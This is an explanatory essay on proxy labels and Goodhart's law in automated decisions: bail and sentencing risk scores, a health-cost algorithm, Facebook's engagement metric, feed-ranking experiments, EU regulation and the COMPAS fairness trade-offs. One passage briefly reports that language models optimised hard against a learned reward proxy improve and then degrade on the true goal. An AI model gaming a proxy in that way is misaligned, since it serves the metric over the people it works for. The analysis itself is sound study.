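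*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions, so researchers can compare automated predictions only with human decisions, not with a defendant's actual risk. That is right about defendants whom no judge releases, but a bit too strong for the rest, because the comparison between lenient and strict judges uses real outcomes. An agency that wants to rely on a bail model should ask how much of the promised gain comes from each group.

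### When health cost stood in for health need

The clearest demonstration of label bias comes from medicine, where researchers could check the label against something closer to $Y^*$. American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and use commercial software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. It estimated each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient way to summarise a patient's needs. Insurers already record it, and sick people generally cost more.

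The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Scores in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

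The software's cost forecasts were close to unbiased. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But a Black patient cost about $1,800 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, probably for reasons including poorer access to care and worse treatment by doctors. The scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, and testing only the cost forecasts would not have revealed this.

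Obermeyer and colleagues also used the hospital data to train three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. They tested the models on patients whose records they had not used in training.

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
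| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group offered help, to 26.7 per cent. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the programme exists to find them. The study's most quoted result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health to replace healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. A forecast can't use that information, so 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice.

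Doctors made the final choice about enrolment but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent there would have been if the hospital had drawn people at random from each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to train the model on a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The team tested this on existing data and hoped to put an improved version into use later.

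Regulators reacted within a day of publication. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* that on 25 October 2019 New York's financial and health departments wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group, telling the company to prove that the software was not biased or stop using it. The letter named the product, Impact Pro, and called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators asked the right question, because the company could not answer it by showing that Impact Pro predicted cost accurately.

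*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical records miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. A count of diagnosed conditions therefore probably still understates how ill some Black patients are, though by less than their medical bills do.

### The case for re-arrest

The main argument for using re-arrest as a label is that courts cannot measure offending directly. The alternatives also have serious problems. A label based on new convictions excludes many false arrests, but it misses even more crimes and reflects prosecutors' decisions and plea bargaining. People asked about their own crimes have good reasons to lie. Victim surveys can show how much crime happens in a group or an area, but they rarely identify the offender, so they cannot provide labels for individual defendants.

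Defenders of re-arrest as a proxy also point out that judges read arrest records. If the score were abolished, judges would still use the proxy, but nobody could measure how. Judges also use this information poorly. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reported an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

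This is a fairly strong defence of using arrest data somewhere in the process, but a weaker one of calling the result a risk of reoffending. A judge who hears that three of a defendant's arrests came from street searches on one block can discount them, while a formula still counts all three. A score also looks like independent evidence, so a judge who has already read the criminal record may count the same arrests twice.

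Developers can narrow the gap between label and goal without a perfect measure. Police have a lot of discretion over arrests for drug possession or disorderly conduct. They usually have less over arrests for serious violence, because a victim or witness has often called them. A label limited to arrests for serious violence should therefore reflect behaviour more closely, although these arrests are rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from. At the least, the prediction should be labelled "chance of being arrested again" in the report to the judge.

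### What a forecast leaves out of a sentence

Even if a developer solved all of this and could predict $Y^*$ perfectly, a judge would still not know what sentence to pass. Brenner, Gersen and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, counted at least ten American states that use risk assessments at sentencing, mainly to estimate the chance of reoffending. That chance bears most directly on incapacitation, which means preventing crimes by locking up the person who would commit them. Sentences also have other purposes, some of which conflict with incapacitation.

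Desert is the idea that punishment should fit the wrong a person has done, whereas a risk score estimates how likely they are to reoffend. A man who kills his business partner at 70 may be very unlikely to offend again, and a persistent shoplifter may be almost certain to, but hardly anyone thinks the shoplifter should get the longer sentence. Age makes the conflict sharper. The toy score described earlier rated a younger defendant as riskier than an older one with the same record, but many courts treat youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and so less to blame.

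For rehabilitation, the judge needs to know how much a particular sentence would change the person's behaviour:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid \text{prison}) - P(Y^*=1 \mid \text{treatment})$$

Two defendants may both have a 60 per cent risk of reoffending after prison. Drug treatment might cut one defendant's risk to 30 per cent and do nothing for the other. A single risk score would be the same for both, although the first has a much better claim to a place in treatment. Even a correct prediction of a defendant's future would not show whether the sentence will deter other people, because that depends on what they hear about it and how likely they think they are to be caught.

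One compromise, associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris, is to let what the offender deserves set the upper and lower limits of the sentence, and to consider risk only when choosing between them. This leaves open how much weight the judge should give risk within that range, which is a moral choice that a legislature or a court has to defend. Wisconsin's supreme court was less strict when it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, allowing the risk score as one factor among many as long as it did not determine the outcome.

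### A checklist for choosing a label

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts social scientists' methods to software. It separates what an institution wants to measure from how it measures it, and evaluates whether the measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it would give the same result, and valid, meaning that it captures the right thing. Validity comes in degrees, so the answers below should go to a forum with the evidence attached rather than as a list of passes and fails.

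1. Write down the goal and the label in full, side by side. COMPAS defined recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which puts a petty theft and a murder in the same category.
2. List the ways an event can go unrecorded and the ways a record can appear without an event, then estimate both for each group. Where nobody has good estimates, work out how large a difference would explain the gap in scores. In the example of the two groups, police would have to catch reoffenders 1.5 times as often in one group as in the other, and people who know the local police can judge whether that is plausible.
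3. Count the people with no recorded outcome, and report the results under several different assumptions about them.
4. Measure the same person twice. A New York teacher, Tim Clifford, got 6 out of 100 from a model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next, and Jacobs and Wallach think it very unlikely that his teaching had changed that much.
5. Compare the score with a measure that has different flaws. Agreement between COMPAS and another tool trained on arrests proves little, because both could be wrong in the same way.
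6. Check whether the score is really tracking something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets out a statistical test of whether a model predicts re-arrest better than it predicts something it has no business measuring, such as whether the defendant is under 25, or the defendant's race. A model that can't pass should worry its users. A pass is only mildly reassuring, since the paper itself calls re-arrest a debatable proxy.
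7. Look at outcomes that the developers left out of the model, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood pressure.
8. Train a second model on another reasonable label and see who moves across the threshold. If many people do, the choice of label is a policy decision, and someone with the authority to make policy should sign it.
9. Ask who gains from the label. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the people who build and use these systems as agents of the public who may choose a proxy that suits themselves. They propose that lopsided errors, or large disparities between groups, should oblige those people to explain the choice and disclose more. An insurer that wants to spend less has an obvious reason to like a cost label.
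10. Consider what using the score will do to the world it measures, including whether people will start working to improve the number instead of the thing it stands for.

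## Checking what happens when the proxy is pursued hard

A proxy can pass every test on past records and still fail once an institution tries to raise it. Those records often come from a time when nobody was trying to do so, and the proxy's link to the goal may have depended on that.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's version is more worrying because the institution loses a good measure and also gets worse at what it was measuring.

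### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$. Choosing the cases with the highest $M$ favours those with high $G$, but also those with high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. If $G$ and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case 10 points above average on the proxy will typically be only 5 points above average on the goal. An analyst can allow for this by discounting high scores, but the effect remains to some degree with any imperfect measure.

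In extremal Goodhart, selecting hard on a proxy leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so their readings stop tracking damage in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart happens when the institution's action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A company might use past wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind.

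In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the proxy for their own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The risk of gaming is one point in favour of risk scores that use fixed factors, like Louisiana's. A prisoner can't fake his age at first arrest, but he could sit through a course just for the certificate.

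Pushing a proxy too far may be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are fairly common, selecting hard on the proxy tends to pick the cases that have them.

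### A theorem about leaving things out

Even a proxy that measures some things without noise can omit others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). People care about $L$ features of the world, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with each feature. Once the limit is reached, increasing one feature requires reducing another. The proxy $\tilde{U}$ covers only $J < L$ of the features. Each feature $i$ has a floor $b_i$, and the system gradually changes the world until $\tilde{U}$ is as high as possible.

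The first result is that if the world reaches a stable state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources for a feature the proxy includes.

The main theorem needs one condition: for every $u$, the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad. Then for any level $u$, however low, and any omitted feature $k$, there is a number $B$ such that

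$$b_k < B \;\Rightarrow\; U(s^{(t)}) \le u \text{ for all sufficiently large } t,$$

provided that the proxy approaches its maximum over time. In words, if an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually makes people as badly off as you like. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with the features it includes. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it some proxy and some path avoid the guaranteed loss.

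Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a ranking system whose designer values four things equally: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The proxy includes only the first two. The squares of all four quantities can add up to at most 100. The stages below use invented numbers, with a floor of zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
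|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves at every stage, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady success. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers true utility by nearly 2. True utility stops falling there only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

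The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and in the table the first half of the optimisation is worthwhile. It also assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy or stops the system. The resource limit fits a social media feed well, because users have only so much attention. It fits less well when a bail judge reads a risk score, because the judge isn't trying to reduce re-arrests by every available means. A corrections department whose budget depended on its re-arrest rate would be closer to the model.

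Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted features, so that gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. They admit this is hard, because the list of omitted features is long and largely unknown. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers the features with the most value per unit of resource, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} / \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$. In the example this ratio is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for well-being, so a proxy based on revenue and engagement makes sense. Past the best point, well-being has the higher ratio, and the designer should switch the proxy or turn the system off. This remedy works only if the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the proxy is reviewed, and if somebody can observe well-being at least occasionally.

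*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the same rise and fall in experiments on language models. The researchers treated one model's scores as the true goal and trained other models to imitate those scores as proxies. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true score first rose and then fell.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encourage people to interact with friends and family, which research suggested was better for them than passively watching videos. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

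Facebook called the new proxy "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers. Before multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with 10 likes and four long, furious comments would score 130.

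The change worked by its own measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved, although people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said their feeds had got worse.

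Publishers and politicians noticed what the formula rewarded. The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, citing a post about white people's faults that drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Each source is weak on its own, because BuzzFeed wanted its traffic back and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and a party seems to have little reason to invent a story that makes it look so cynical.

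The angry emoji had a more basic flaw. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show dislike, although a click made Facebook show similar posts more often. Facebook cut the emoji's ranking weight from 5 to 4 in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. The company cut the weight to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

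Facebook's engineers also found some simple gaming. A comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until the engineers stopped counting one-character comments.

Zuckerberg feared that other fixes would reduce engagement. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, on one condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a means to users' well-being, but by then the prospect of lowering it could block a change meant to protect them. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares for political posts.

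Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that ranking changes were not their source. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with it.

### Testing the feed on its readers

Stone's reply raises a fair question about cause, since people choose whom to follow and may just like angry posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order,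 without being told to compare the two feeds.

The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to the chronological feed. An effect of 0.24 would move the average tweet to just under the 60th percentile if ratings followed a normal curve.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
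| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's tests had shown that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. So for political tweets, the ranking raised the proxy while giving people less of what they said they wanted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and each person rated tweets from only one moment.

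Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy and leave things out too. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this one-sided filtering, but the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

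Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Participants felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and about 2 points colder when they were moved up. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and rewards for engagement together increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

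The largest of these tests is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which compared five alternative rankings with a control group across Facebook, X and Reddit. It recruited 9,386 adults between July and October 2024. Three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance changed significantly: polarisation (which fell), positive experiences on the platforms, and active time. The other seven, including mental health and support for partisan violence, showed no significant change. In a sample this size even a small change can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that changing the ranking would greatly reduce polarisation.

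Other experiments found no effect on attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no significant change in polarisation over periods of up to three months. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a companion experiment that reduced reshared posts and also had no effect on polarised opinions.

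These results count against the idea that a ranking formula quickly makes readers hate each other. They are much weaker evidence about cases like the Polish party's, because an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change publishers' incentives. Both the treatment and control groups still read posts written to suit the old formula. Milli and colleagues make the same point about Guess's study. This limitation is a good reason to run bigger experiments, but platforms' critics can't treat the untested effect as if someone had measured it.

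### Holding platforms to account for design

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so claimants have started to sue over design instead. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), which was for $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

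The money is trivial to companies of this size. The verdict will matter if it survives appeal and other claimants can win with the same argument. It would still leave a difficult line to draw, because a feed harms people partly through the posts it selects.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more direct route by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including through ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. Its preliminary view was that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm these could do. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, users could easily dismiss the app's time-management tools, and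 the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, put the maximum fine at 6 per cent of the global turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, as Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). In November it returned to TikTok, this time over how the platform ranks videos. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. The Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that this can harm people when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.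 TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

All three EU findings are preliminary, so the companies can reply before the Commission decides. In Bovens's terms, the companies now have to explain their design to a forum that can punish them, but these findings impose no penalty. The November case comes closest to the problem with proxies, because in it the Commission questions what the feed learns from a click. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) wants the case to produce binding design rules rather than quick fixes. That seems right if the alternative is a pop-up reminder that users can dismiss while the ranking stays the same.

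### Counting output inside an institution

Institutions also use proxies to judge their own staff, often without any software. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) collects real cases in which people overemphasised a metric. A complaints team that must close 20 cases a day will tend to start with the easy ones, and may close hard ones without investigating them. An army creates a similar incentive when it counts the military targets its software produces.

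The number of posts removed is an especially poor measure of moderation. Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break the rules in one year and the platform removes 8,000. The next year they publish 30,000 and it removes 9,000. Reported removals rise by 12.5 per cent, while the number of rule-breaking posts left online rises from 2,000 to 21,000. The moderation team could also raise the count by deleting harmless posts. A better measure is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, estimated by having people check a random sample.

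Facebook once made a subtler version of this mistake. Its software halved the scores of posts it judged harmful, which should have pushed them down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion. Anyone counting demotions would have thought the system was working, even though a post whose score fell from a billion to half a billion could stay at the top of the feed.

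### Signs of divergence

The clearest sign of trouble is a proxy that keeps rising while an independent measure of the goal stays flat or falls. A platform can get such a measure by regularly asking a random sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time. It should report the answers separately for the highest-ranked posts, because a proxy can look fine on average and still fail at the top, where the optimisation is strongest. A parole board can likewise check how people with the best scores fare after release, using a measure other than arrests.

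Other warnings are scores far outside the usual range and sudden growth in actions that take almost no effort, such as Facebook's one-character comments. Staff can read the highest-scoring cases every week and cap how much any one signal can add to a score. They can spot people adapting to the proxy by following the same publishers over time to see whether their posts are getting angrier. They can also ask publishers directly, and the Polish party openly told Facebook that it had adapted.

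Keeping a small random group of users on the old ranking for a year or more also helps, but it misses changes in what publishers write, because users on both rankings read the same publishers. Switching whole countries at different, randomly chosen times would capture more of that effect. This is feasible, since Facebook had already changed its reshare rule in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

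These checks are of little use unless someone can act on the results. Facebook's surveys turned negative in the summer of 2018. Staff proposed cutting the angry emoji's weight more than once, but it kept some of that weight until September 2020. Before launch, an institution should write down how far the independent measure may fall before the proxy must change, and give the power to order that change to someone whose own performance isn't judged by the proxy.

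## Measuring errors and choosing who bears them

Even if a risk score uses a sensible proxy and nobody tries to game it, it will be wrong about many people. It will flag some defendants who would not have reoffended and miss some who go on to commit crimes. An institution can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so somebody has to choose how to balance errors that hurt different people.

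### Counting the four outcomes

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) described two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS rated her high risk, with a score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated him low risk, with a score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing from a warehouse.

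Going by the charges on record, Borden was a false positive and Prater a false negative. Two hand-picked cases can't show how often either error happens. To measure that, an evaluator has to sort everyone into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| | Not arrested again | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | False positive (FP) | True positive (TP) |
| Not flagged | True negative (TN) | False negative (FN) |

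People often confuse the rates that come out of this table, because each one divides by a different group:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of everyone whom police arrest again.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share flagged among people whom police do not arrest again: FP/(FP + TN).
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share missed among people whom police do arrest again: FN/(FN + TP).
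- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people whom police arrest again: TP/(TP + FP).

The false positive rate matters to a defendant who intends to stay out of trouble, but a judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which can be very low when the outcome is rare. About 11 per cent of the Broward defendants were arrested for a violent offence within two years. Among those flagged by COMPAS's separate score for violent crime, only 20 per cent were.

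### ProPublica's figures for Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in nearly 4 per cent of a sample they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To calculate error rates, they treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag for likely reoffending.

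| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Longer criminal records explain part of this gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated that the odds of a false flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

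The reporters also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in the sample when they assembled the data. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high, but the correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

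### The reply from Northpointe and Flores

Northpointe objected that these error rates did not account for the two groups' different base rates, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* repeats this criticism. Northpointe argued that positive predictive value (PPV) was the right test, and COMPAS came close to passing it.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar argument without endorsing COMPAS or its use in sentencing. They reanalysed data on 5,278 of the defendants and found that Black and white defendants in the same risk category had similar rearrest rates, a property called calibration. The rates were 29 per cent for white defendants and 35 per cent for Black defendants in the low-risk category, 53 and 56 per cent in the medium-risk category, and 73 and 75 per cent in the high-risk category.

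Some of Flores and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They complained that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for the defendants awaiting trial whom Broward County scored. That is a good criticism of the county, but ProPublica could only audit what the county was doing. They also objected to grouping medium and high scores together. When they flagged only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The gap shrank in percentage points, but Black defendants were now nearly three times as likely to be falsely flagged.

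The scores were also poorly calibrated between men and women. ProPublica found that police rearrested 61 per cent of men scored as high-risk but only 48 per cent of women scored as high-risk, so a judge who read a high score the same way for both would have been too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and its critics mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones should be equal across racial groups. Simple algebra shows why COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

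Take a group of $N$ people. Police will arrest $Np$ of them again, and the tool flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of those. These true positives are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so each one comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the $N(1-p)$ people whom police will not arrest again gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

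Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The tool performs equally well for both groups on two measures, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The identity follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's hunch.

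A developer can shift the inequality from one measure to another. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward to the white rate, while giving both groups the same PPV, would make the tool miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants whom police later arrested, up from 28 per cent. A court could instead use a different threshold for each race, which would equalise both error rates but make "high risk" mean something different for each group. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the better choice. In the United States, a rule that openly treated defendants differently by race would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

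Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, police arrest 30 per cent again.
- Balance for the negative class: people whom police will not arrest again have the same average score in both groups.
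- Balance for the positive class: people whom police will arrest again have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let $x$ be the average score of people whom police will not arrest again, and $y$ the average score of those whom they will. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of re-arrests, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, which rearranges to

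$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then either $p$ is the same too, or $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Even with equal base rates, a tool that satisfies every condition can be useless, because a court could meet them all by giving every defendant the same score.

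### What the theorems do not excuse

Some inequality in error rates was mathematically inevitable, but the size of the gap depends on how accurate the vendor's tool is. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, its false positive rates would be 10 and about 4 per cent instead of 40 and 17. The ratio would be the same, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. The vendor should still have to explain why its predictions were no better, and whether another tool would have done less damage.

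Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A developer could score each defendant by the average reoffending rate in their neighbourhood, ignoring everything else, even a clean criminal record, and the scores could still be perfectly calibrated. Calibration is a reasonable minimum, because without it a judge can't take a score at face value, but it doesn't show that the developer used the available information well.

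Both theorems also assume that the recorded label is correct. If two groups differ in arrest rates but not in crime rates, the exception for equal base rates could apply to crime, which is what the court cares about. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

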